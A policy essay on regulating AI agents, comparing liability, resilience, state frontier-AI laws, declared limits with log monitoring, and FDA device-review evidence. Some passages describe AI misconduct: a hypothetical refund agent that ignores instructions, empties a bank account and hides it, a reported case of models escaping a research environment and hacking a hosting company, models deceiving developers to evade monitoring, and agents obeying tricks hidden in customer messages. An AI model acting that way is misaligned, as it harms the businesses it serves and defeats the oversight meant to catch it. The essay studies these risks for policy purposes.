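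The objection fits SB 53 badly on that test, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. It would fit much better against a rule requiring a certificate for every agent. If a certificate cost 50,000 dollars, a national retailer could spread that over millions of orders, while a small shop might never earn it back. But liability also favours large companies, because they can pay lawyers for years and survive losing a case.

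### Resilience as well as liability

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this general approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though they rely on courts less than the politicians do. They use a classification from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who describe two ways of governing a technology before harm occurs (risk analysis and precaution) and two ways of dealing with harm afterwards (liability and resilience).

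Narayanan and Kapoor think the first pair suits AI poorly because the risks are so hard to know before people use a system. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is marketing or phishing. The information that would show this is outside the model, so testing the model won't reveal it. They think liability works better, but it is often unclear who caused a harm, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work.

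Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put most weight on resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For phishing, that means better email filters and browsers, which also stop emails written by people. They contrast this with restricting powerful AI to a few trusted hands, which gets harder as the technology gets cheaper and leaves society depending on a few companies. If that restriction fails, nobody will have built or practised the other defences. They do want governments to collect evidence, for example through incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

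For the refund agent, resilience might mean that the payment service holds every large refund for a day so that a person can cancel it, and that the shop keeps backups the agent can't reach. This is a serious answer to the argument from irreversible harm, because it lets people undo some actions that would otherwise be permanent. It can't undo every harm, such as the leak of a customer database. These defences also take time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, but someone who expects it to take a few years has much less reason to think the defences will be ready.

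### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly follow this approach. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California as choosing transparency and disclosure over restrictions on capability, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds that all three laws share a common set of duties. The laws cover frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Llama 3.1 405B is below this threshold, though it exceeds the EU's.

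SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and summaries of its risk assessments. This is a kind of declaration, but it describes a model rather than the actions an agent may take, and nobody has to approve it.

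New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit covers the developer's internal controls and whether it has published and followed its framework. The developer must publish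 the report, with redactions, within 30 days, but the auditor can't stop a release.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in the same four ways:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
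- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

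| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Determining that one has occurred, or having grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
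| Illinois SB 315 | Having grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

An agent exceeding its permissions would not normally count as an incident under any of the three. Suppose the refund agent ignores its instructions and empties the shop's bank account. The shop has no duty to report it, because it didn't train a frontier model. The model's developer has no duty either, because nobody was injured and the loss was far below a billion dollars. Even hiding the act from the shop wouldn't count, because the fourth definition covers only deception of the developer.

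It is unclear whether even a notorious case would meet any of the definitions. Kahn recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. Unless the attack injured someone or did enormous damage, only the fourth definition could apply. Lawyers could argue about whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

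Earlier drafts of these laws were broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original New York text included, as an example of a safety incident, a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, if this suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The amended law drops this example, which might well have covered an agent that exceeded its permissions. A California Assembly committee analysis records that legislators there narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. These changes weaken the laws as a form of monitoring, since near misses often reveal a danger before it causes harm.

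The penalties are small too. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first offence and 30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at 65 billion dollars a year in August. At that rate, the company takes in a million dollars about every eight minutes. All three states require every frontier developer to report, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so.

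New York and Illinois expressly give private citizens no right to sue over a breach of these laws, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the fines. The state laws therefore mainly produce information. Victims can still sue under ordinary liability law, and most of the punishment for actual harm has to come from those suits.

### When liability is enough

The classic economic analysis of this question is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident by *d*, and the accident would do harm *h*. The precaution is worthwhile for society if *c* < *d* × *h*. A firm that always pays for all the harm it causes makes the same comparison, so nobody needs to tell it what to do. But if victims succeed in suing with probability *q*, and the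 firm has assets of only *w*, it will take the precaution only if

*c* < *d* × *q* × min(*h*, *w*).

Suppose an extra test costs 20,000 dollars and cuts the chance of a 5-million-dollar data leak from 2% to 1%. The test is worth doing because it prevents 50,000 dollars of expected harm. But a firm with one million dollars in assets can lose no more than that, so the test would save it only 10,000 dollars and it skips the test. A rich firm also skips it if only 30% of victims would sue successfully, because the test then saves the firm only 15,000 dollars.

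Shavell also argues that if a firm understands a risk and the cost of reducing it better than the regulator does, it is better to let the firm decide what to do and hold it liable for its mistakes. If the regulator knows more, it should set the rule. Liability also costs less to run, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator has to examine careful firms as well. Shavell concludes that neither method is adequate alone and that society often does best to use both.

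Makers of agents usually know more about them than a regulator would, because they chose the tools and ran the tests. Lorica also expects government agencies to struggle to hire people who understand frontier systems. If a maker will pay in full for any harm, its private knowledge is a reason not to require certification before release. Supporters of certification draw the opposite conclusion from that knowledge, but they are comparing what the maker knows with what its customers know, while Shavell compares the injurer's knowledge with the regulator's.

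A business that deploys somebody else's agent is in a weaker position, because it knows its own customers and refund policy but not how the agent behaves at other businesses. A regulator that collected reports from all of them could learn things that no single business knows, and perhaps the maker doesn't either. This supports broad incident reporting, but it doesn't by itself justify a veto before release.

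Injurers are more likely to escape suit for some types of harm than for others. If the refund agent underpays 100,000 customers by $3 each, the total loss is $300,000, but hardly anyone will sue over their share. A class action, in which many victims sue together, could solve this if a lawyer notices the underpayment. People whose data an agent leaked may never find out which company leaked it. The cause of harm can be easier to prove for agents than for drugs, because a patient's heart attack has many possible causes, while a log of tool calls can show exactly which agent sent which file. But the company that keeps the log is the one the victim wants to sue, so the law would have to require companies to preserve it.

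Victims would also have to work out whom to sue. Lorica asks how a court would distinguish a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. If the refund agent obeys a customer's trick message, the model's developer can say the shop should have capped refunds, and the shop can say the model should have recognised the trick. New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible. A court can split the damages, but the uncertainty lowers *q* for both companies, so each has less reason to take care.

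Companies' ability to pay varies most of all. Investors valued Anthropic at 965 billion dollars in May 2026, so it could pay for nearly any ordinary accident, though not for a pandemic that its model helped someone start. A start-up that builds agents on another company's model may have almost no assets. A small shop can cover a wrong refund but probably not the leak of its whole customer database. The case for liability is therefore strongest when a solvent company causes ordinary harm, and weakest when the harm is enormous or the company has almost nothing to pay with.

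Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap, since the insurer would pay when the company couldn't. An insurer would want to inspect an agent before covering it, and would charge more if the agent could change bank details. An agent that no insurer would cover would be illegal to deploy, so insurers would do much of a certifier's job. Lorica finds the idea interesting but isn't sure the market would work, because insurers have few past losses on which to base a price.

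## The case for declaring limits in advance and checking them in use

A third position combines parts of the other two. Makers would have to file a declaration of an agent's limits before release, but most could then release it at once. Only agents that could do serious or irreversible damage would first need a certificate from an outsider. After release, somebody would continuously compare each agent's logs with its declaration.

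The refund agent's declaration might fit on a page. The agent may look up orders and refund them. It may not refund more than the customer paid, send more than three refunds a week to one address, or change bank details. The shop can turn the agent on the same day it files the declaration. A program checks every tool call and reports any that breaks a rule. If the shop wants the agent to pay new suppliers, a certifier has to review that permission first, because money sent to a stranger is hard to get back.

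Supporters can argue that makers would mostly be declaring what they already know, at least when the tools are narrow. A declaration would also help victims in court, because they could show that the shop let the agent exceed limits the shop itself had declared, rather than having to work out what the agent was supposed to do. That would make a lawsuit easier to win, so the shop would have more reason to take care.

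But comparing logs with a declaration would not catch the refunds for empty boxes, so somebody also has to watch losses and complaints. The comparison comes too late to stop a harmful call, so software outside the agent has to block the call first. Somebody also has to sort agents by risk before release, which requires some of the foresight that this approach is meant to make unnecessary.

Some rules are also hard to check automatically. A program can compare a refund with the price of an order exactly, but deciding whether an agent gave a customer misleading advice takes a person or another AI model, and that model makes mistakes of its own. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper on generative AI devices this year, asking how anyone should evaluate a machine that supervises another machine.

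*FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) argues that repeated checks of a medical AI system's performance where it is used should be central to its development. But FDA would add these checks to premarket review, whereas under the third position, most agents would skip that review.

### Predetermined change control plans

The closest medical model is the predetermined change control plan, which lets a device maker make changes that FDA has authorised in advance, such as retraining software on new data. Congress added these plans to device law in December 2022. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a version from December 2024. A plan has the same three parts under both versions.

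The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and its expected effect on the device's performance. The December version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will install the updates, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.

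The second part, the modification protocol, explains how, for each change, the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and tell users. The maker must set the pass marks for the tests in advance, so it can't lower them after a poor result. The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

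A plan can't cover everything. The table gives some of the guidance's examples, with rough equivalents for the refund agent:

| Change to a device | Can a plan cover it? | Equivalent for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy | Yes | A retrained model that has to pass the original tests |
| Accepting images from another make of scanner | Yes | Reading orders from a new database |
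| Use in a specific group within the original patient population | Sometimes | Handling a type of product with its own return rules |
| A new intended use | No | Offering customers loans |
| A change to the plan itself | No | Lowering a pass mark or raising the refund limit |

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, have updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The makers also had to compare the two versions on subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was no worse for any subgroup.

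A maker that follows its plan needs no further permission, but it has to follow the plan exactly, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out. If the retrained software misses a pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" legally, and FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

FDA doesn't check each update made under a change control plan before release. The maker runs the tests, decides whether the device passed and keeps the records. If the maker later submits the device for some other change, it has to summarise the earlier updates, but FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. FDA therefore certifies the plan once, as a declaration, and then largely trusts the maker to follow it. Having an outsider check logs continuously would be stricter.

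To get 510(k) clearance, a maker must show that a new device is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan, FDA requires the maker to compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan, unless FDA has cleared an updated version in a later submission. This prevents a rival from claiming equivalence to software that FDA has never reviewed in its current form. A regulator that admitted agents by comparison with existing ones would need a similar rule, because an agent could have been updated a dozen times before a competitor copied it.

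### Few plans, and thin public records

Most makers of medical AI don't use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University found 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The team calls this a possible missed opportunity and suspects there are barriers that nobody has identified yet.

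*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher count, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. A third review, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, of which FDA cleared 22 in 2025. That leaves at most 12 for 2024, not 15, so the last two counts can't both be right unless they define something differently. Inconsistent records may partly explain the difference. For 9 of the 34 devices in the third review, FDA's public database didn't match the device's own summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the conflict by hand.

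The public record also lacks detail. In Dabek's study, 72% of the plans publicly reported all four elements assessed: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. In the radiology review, public documentation averaged 5 on a scale from 0 to 8. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified what drop in performance would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may well be more specific, because FDA lets makers keep trade secrets out of the public versions. But a hospital often can't find out whether an update followed the plan. If agents' declarations were equally vague, nobody outside the company could check a log against them.

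The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes the maker defined in its original assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition has to be. A proposed reform of EU device law would also add change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that makers now often freeze their AI after release because updating it could mean a costly new assessment. The same paper warns that plans help only with changes the maker can foresee at submission.

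This limit matters a lot for agents because the shop can foresee wanting a better model for its refund agent, but probably not which model or what new abilities it will have. FDA's plans don't permit unrestricted model replacement, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. A plan for the refund agent could still allow a new model if it keeps the same tools and limits and passes the same tests in simulation. Those tests might miss a problem that only the new model has, which is an argument for watching its logs most closely in the first weeks.

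### Modified devices and recalls

Changes deserve this attention because devices that change more often are also recalled more often. After FDA grants premarket approval to a high-risk device, the maker files a supplement to request permission to modify it. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 devices approved from 2008 to 2019 and their 10,776 supplements. By the end of 2021, makers had recalled 97 of the devices, 20 of them in Class I, the most serious category. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall, after adjustment for the medical specialty and the riskiest type of supplement.

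These figures compare devices that changed a lot with devices that changed less, not modified devices with unmodified ones, because the median device received 2.5 supplements a year. The model also uses the square root of the number of supplements, because the raw number violated one of its assumptions, so it would be unwise to multiply the 28% up for a device with ten extra supplements.

The association might not be causal. As Dubin and colleagues acknowledge, how often people use a device could affect both numbers. If surgeons implant one pacemaker in 200,000 patients and another in 2,000, a fault in the first is more likely to be noticed, and its maker has more reason to keep improving it. Problems with a device could also lead to supplements, rather than result from them. A maker that hears of broken wires may file a supplement to strengthen them and later recall the old stock. Complicated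 devices may also need more changes and fail more often.

About two-thirds of the supplements concerned manufacturing processes, such as sterilisation, and many of these changes were probably harmless. Only 132 supplements (1.2%) were of the type that requires clinical data. That type showed no separate association with recalls after adjustment. The researchers suggest the clinical data may have offered some protection, but with so few of these supplements, the study could easily have missed an effect.

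In a few cases the link between a change and a recall is much more direct. In 2010 FDA approved a design change to one part of the HeartMate II, a pump that helps a failing heart. In 2012 the pump had a Class I recall because pieces in that part were coming loose. FDA's database doesn't connect the two events, and Dubin and colleagues could link them only because other researchers had studied the case. For most recalls, nobody has published such an analysis.

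If frequent changes predict recalls for any reason, it makes sense for a regulator to check the most frequently updated devices first, even without knowing whether the changes cause the recalls. Making devices harder to change would help only if the changes themselves do harm, and it would also delay repairs. For agents, this favours recording every update and monitoring what follows over requiring approval for each one.

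A public log of updates would also allow a better study. If researchers knew the hour an agent changed and had its tool calls from before and after, they could compare the same agent on the same work. The comparison would be stronger if the maker first gave the new version to a random half of its customers.

### The AI AGENT Act

S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, is the bill in Congress that comes closest to this position for agents. The bill is partly about competition. It would require large online platforms to let in agents that act for consumers, for example by shopping or managing an account. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, hopes independent agents could help people find better deals and get past manipulative design. In return for access, agent providers would accept duties to their users.

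The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that Warner released in June, would require a provider to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC could accept registration by self-attestation, the provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or a recognised certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. An agent could apparently operate for nearly six months before anyone had examined it, which is more acceptable for a shopping assistant than for an agent that manages somebody's savings.

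Certifiers would be private bodies that publish standards and periodically assess agents against them. Their certificate would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning the FTC would assume that the agent meets its duties unless someone brought evidence that it doesn't. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the presumption remains in the bill as introduced. Certification would be optional, but a provider without it would not have the presumption in a dispute.

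The bill handles permissions through delegation. It defines the agents it covers as acting for a user in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A user might let an agent buy groceries but not change the account password, and could withdraw the permission at any time. The agent could never have more access than the user has. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only if the user expressly agreed, and the second agent would have the same duties. That rule would close part of the loophole in Osogami's step limit, which lets an agent that has used up its steps leave notes for another agent to continue.

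The agent would also have to keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request. The bill directs NIST, the US standards institute, to find or write technical standards for auditable records and for limited permissions. But the draft doesn't require anyone to read the records continuously. The user may have them deleted, and the FTC only has to "regularly assess" compliance.

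If an agent violated its duties, the FTC could remove the agent's provider from the registry, and platforms could then block that provider's agents. For fines, each affected user would count as a separate violation, which would help with small harms that nobody sues over.

The AI AGENT Act falls well short of requiring a general declaration of permitted actions. It covers consumer agents on large platforms, which the draft defines as those with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The shop's refund agent is not covered because it works for the shop. Even covered providers would not have to list everything their agents may do. The FTC could set the scope of access for particular commercial settings, but most duties are broad standards, such as acting with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person". A program can't check a log against that standard as it can against a refund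 limit.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill, which is before the Senate's commerce committee, also leaves open who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction or obeys a message meant to trick it. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes a proposal in the same package to require testing of the most advanced AI models in a secure environment before deployment. Together, the two bills would roughly match the amount of checking to the risk.

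### Singapore, California and a FINRA for AI

Singapore has the most detailed official advice on limiting agents, a framework for agentic AI that its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. It recommends that organisations decide before deployment which tools and data an agent may use, require human approval for important steps, test the agent, and monitor it afterwards. These recommendations are close to the third position, but they are voluntary. A company that follows them writes down its agent's limits but does not have to file them anywhere, so outsiders have nothing to compare with the agent's conduct.

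California's SB 813 would add outside certifiers. The version State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations, which later versions call independent verification organisations, to certify AI models and applications. Certification was voluntary, and the original bill offered developers of certified products some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposes a similar system in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to achieve them at the lowest cost.

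Competition among certifiers could make their tests better or easier to pass. A developer that wants protection from lawsuits has a reason to choose the certifier most likely to approve its agent, unless the government checks certifiers' results and removes the lenient ones.

The FINRA-style standards body that Demis Hassabis has proposed would avoid that problem. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and can't switch to a more lenient body. FINRA is private and funded by its members' fees, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A single AI body could still come to depend on the few large labs that pay for it.

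### Who pays the certifier

An obvious weakness of private certification is that the company usually pays its examiner. Europe has relied on this arrangement for medical devices since the 1990s. Private organisations called notified bodies assess most medium- and high-risk devices. Governments designate these bodies, but the device maker chooses one and pays it.

The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and audited it repeatedly, but the company hid the evidence before announced visits. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers such as TÜV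 Rheinland, known as notified bodies, had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the devices themselves, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. Newer EU rules require surprise audits at least once every five years.

In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* approached notified bodies with an invented hip implant whose design resembled one that had been recalled. Some of these bodies were willing to help bring it to market. These cases show that some certifiers were lenient, but not how common they were.

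In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues measured the effect of the incentives in a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

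By that standard, the current American proposals are weak. The draft of the AI AGENT Act would bar a certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. A certifier could still get 40% of its revenue from one provider, or all of it from ten providers that would each leave if it became strict. Illinois forbids the fee for its audits of frontier developers to depend on the result, but an auditor that reports an unfavorable result can still lose next year's contract. Assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would deal with both problems.

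Repeating some of the measurements should take much less work for agents than for factories or implants. A second certifier could check the same log against the same declaration in minutes, and any disagreement would point to a mistake or a lie. The company could still alter the log before handing it over, but in the refund agent's case the payment service keeps its own record of every refund, which the shop can't edit.

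## How much harm premarket review catches

Nobody can directly count the harm that premarket review prevents, because a device that is never sold doesn't injure anyone. Failed applications are easier to count. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, cites a report by congressional auditors that covers 2003 to 2007. FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 submissions for lower-risk devices through the 510(k) route in those years, and approved 78% of 217 original applications for premarket approval of high-risk devices. Roughly 1,300 submissions and 48 applications therefore weren't cleared or approved. Some of those devices might have killed people and others may have been safe but had poor paperwork, and the figures don't show how many were of each kind.

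Most researchers have instead measured what gets past review, which is much easier because recalls and new warnings leave public records. But this doesn't show how many dangerous products review stops. Reviewers who missed 30 may have stopped 300 others or none.

### Drugs that passed

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted later withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious warning a US drug label can carry) and FDA safety communications. By February 2017, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

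Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals. The other 120 were new warnings, which changed what doctors knew about a drug and perhaps which patients they gave it to. So FDA rarely approved a drug that it later judged too dangerous to sell, but it often approved one without knowing about an important risk.

The count of safety events also depends on how closely people studied each drug after approval, because a drug that nobody studied would have no events on record. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the analysis couldn't show whether people were identifying the "right number" of events.

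Some comparisons between drugs suggest that less thorough or more rushed review misses more safety problems. Drugs with accelerated approval, for which FDA accepts an early sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, had later safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. For drugs that FDA approved close to its decision deadline, the rate was 1.9 times as high.

But drugs that FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. If haste were the main problem, the drugs reviewed fastest should have had the highest rate. Reviewers probably finish the easy cases early and argue about the hard ones until the deadline, so the drugs approved at the last minute would include more that were already risky. Haste may still do some damage, but these figures don't show how much.

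### Faults that were there at approval

Devices that go through premarket approval, the strictest US route, do no better. In *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) studied 193 devices approved this way from 2014 to 2023. Craven (2026) reports the results in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. By July 2025, 68 of the devices (35.2%) had had a serious recall, including 20 (10.4%) with a Class I recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval.

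The most interesting figure concerns the causes. The researchers traced 71.7% of the recalls to premarket causes and only 10.6% to postmarket ones. Problems of design or selection were the commonest reason, at 37.2%. The study of modified devices by Dubin and colleagues points the same way, since FDA blamed device design for 56 of the 193 recalls they counted, and for 23 of the 43 in Class I. (The percentages in Craven's account fit a total of about 113 recalls among the 68 devices. If that is right, the 15 devices with more than one recall produced about half of them, and a few very troubled products could be pulling the 71.7% up or down.)

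The 71.7% figure can be used to argue for or against certification. Supporters can say that the faults were already in the devices when FDA approved them, so a better review might have found them. Opponents can say that the strictest review in the country still approved those devices.

Who is right depends on whether anyone could have found the faults in time at a reasonable cost. The main trials behind each approval, called pivotal studies, followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. If the wire in an implant breaks after two years of bending, a nine-month trial won't reveal it, but a laboratory machine that bends the wire a million times might.

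The refund agent could have both kinds of fault. A certifier can spot the stray permission to change bank details by reading the declaration, but probably not the agent's vulnerability to empty-box fraud. A study like Mooghali's would count both as premarket causes, so the 71.7% is closer to an upper limit on the share that better review could have caught than to an estimate of that share.

Mooghali and colleagues concluded that most of what reviewers know at approval doesn't predict recalls. One of the exceptions was the type of control group in the pivotal study, which gives some support to requiring more evidence before release. Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose pivotal study had no control group, 12.4% of those compared with patients from another time, and 6.3% of those with a control group studied at the same time. But only 20 devices had a Class I recall, and the researchers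 tested many characteristics, so this pattern could be partly luck. The small number of recalls also makes the failure to find more predictors weak evidence that none exist.

Devices for which FDA had required a study after approval were also recalled more often, at 40.0% against 22.6% of other devices. The extra studies may have found more faults. Or FDA may require them for devices it considers riskier, which would mean that reviewers had some idea which devices were risky and approved them on condition that someone kept monitoring them.

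Premarket trials are often poor. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites several studies of high-risk heart devices which concluded that the premarket trials were too weak, followed patients too briefly and often measured a stand-in for the result that matters to patients. Some of the harm got past FDA because nobody ran a good test, and those cases provide little evidence about what good tests can find.

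### Copies of recalled devices

FDA's rules let a maker seek 510(k) clearance by comparing a new device with an older one (the predicate), even if the predicate has had a Class I recall. This can be reasonable, because the recall may have been for one bad batch, which wouldn't affect the new device. But if the predicate's design was at fault, the new device could have the same flaw.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. They identified the predicates of 127, and 56 of those devices (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Makers had used 104 of the 156 as predicates for 265 later devices, and 50 of the 104 were predicates for at least one device that also had a Class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices cleared using a recalled predicate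 had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied 35,176 devices that FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. They counted both Class I and Class II recalls, and checked whether the predicate, the earlier device that a new device cites, was still under recall when it was cited. Overall, 11.4% of the devices had a recall. The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls.

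Such devices made up only 0.8% of the sample, or about 280 devices, and 9.3% of 280 is 26. Even if the bad predicates caused all the extra recalls, banning them would have prevented the recall of about 26 of the 4,007 devices that makers recalled. Everhart and colleagues also found more recalls among devices that cited many predicates or very new ones. The finding about new predicates makes sense if nobody has yet had time to discover their faults.

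Neither study compares review with no review. Some kinds of device, such as ventilators, may be hard to make safely, in which case the old and new models will both fail without either causing the other's failure. Matching should remove some of this effect, but probably not all. Still, a risk ratio of 6.4 is large, as one would expect if review only compares a new device with an old one.

The remedy would also take fairly little work. According to the University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, makers don't have to tell FDA that their predicate has an ongoing recall. Everhart wants them to disclose the recall and explain why their own device doesn't have the same problem. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, the paper's senior author, would keep the 510(k) route because it helps innovation and competition.

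A regulator that admitted agents by comparing them with agents already admitted would face a worse version of the same problem. Suppose it admits a second shop's refund agent because the agent has the same tools and limits as the first shop's, and the first agent then turns out to obey instructions that customers hide in their complaints. The regulator would need to know that day which other agents it had admitted because they resembled the first. Everhart's team had to write a program to extract the names of predicates from FDA's documents. Recording those links as data from the start would take almost no effort.

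### The safest-looking route has the most recalls

If strict review works, devices that go through it should be safer than devices that don't. The obvious comparison gives the opposite result. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, took every device that came to market from 2008 to 2017 and followed it to the end of 2019:

| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
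| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices | 310 | 28,246 |
| Share with any recall | 27.1% | 10.7% |
| Share with a Class I recall | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within 9 years | 32.0% | 12.6% |

After allowing for medical specialty and time on the market, approved devices had 2.7 times the hazard (roughly, the risk at any given moment) of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a Class I recall.

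FDA sends a device down the strict route because it is risky in the first place, so a higher recall rate among strictly reviewed devices doesn't show that review makes them dangerous. Suppose that without any review 40% of heart pumps and 10% of thermometers would have a serious fault, and that strict review catches half of the faulty pumps and fixes them. Makers would still recall 20% of the pumps and only 10% of the thermometers, so comparing the two rates would make review look harmful even though it had halved the share of faulty pumps.

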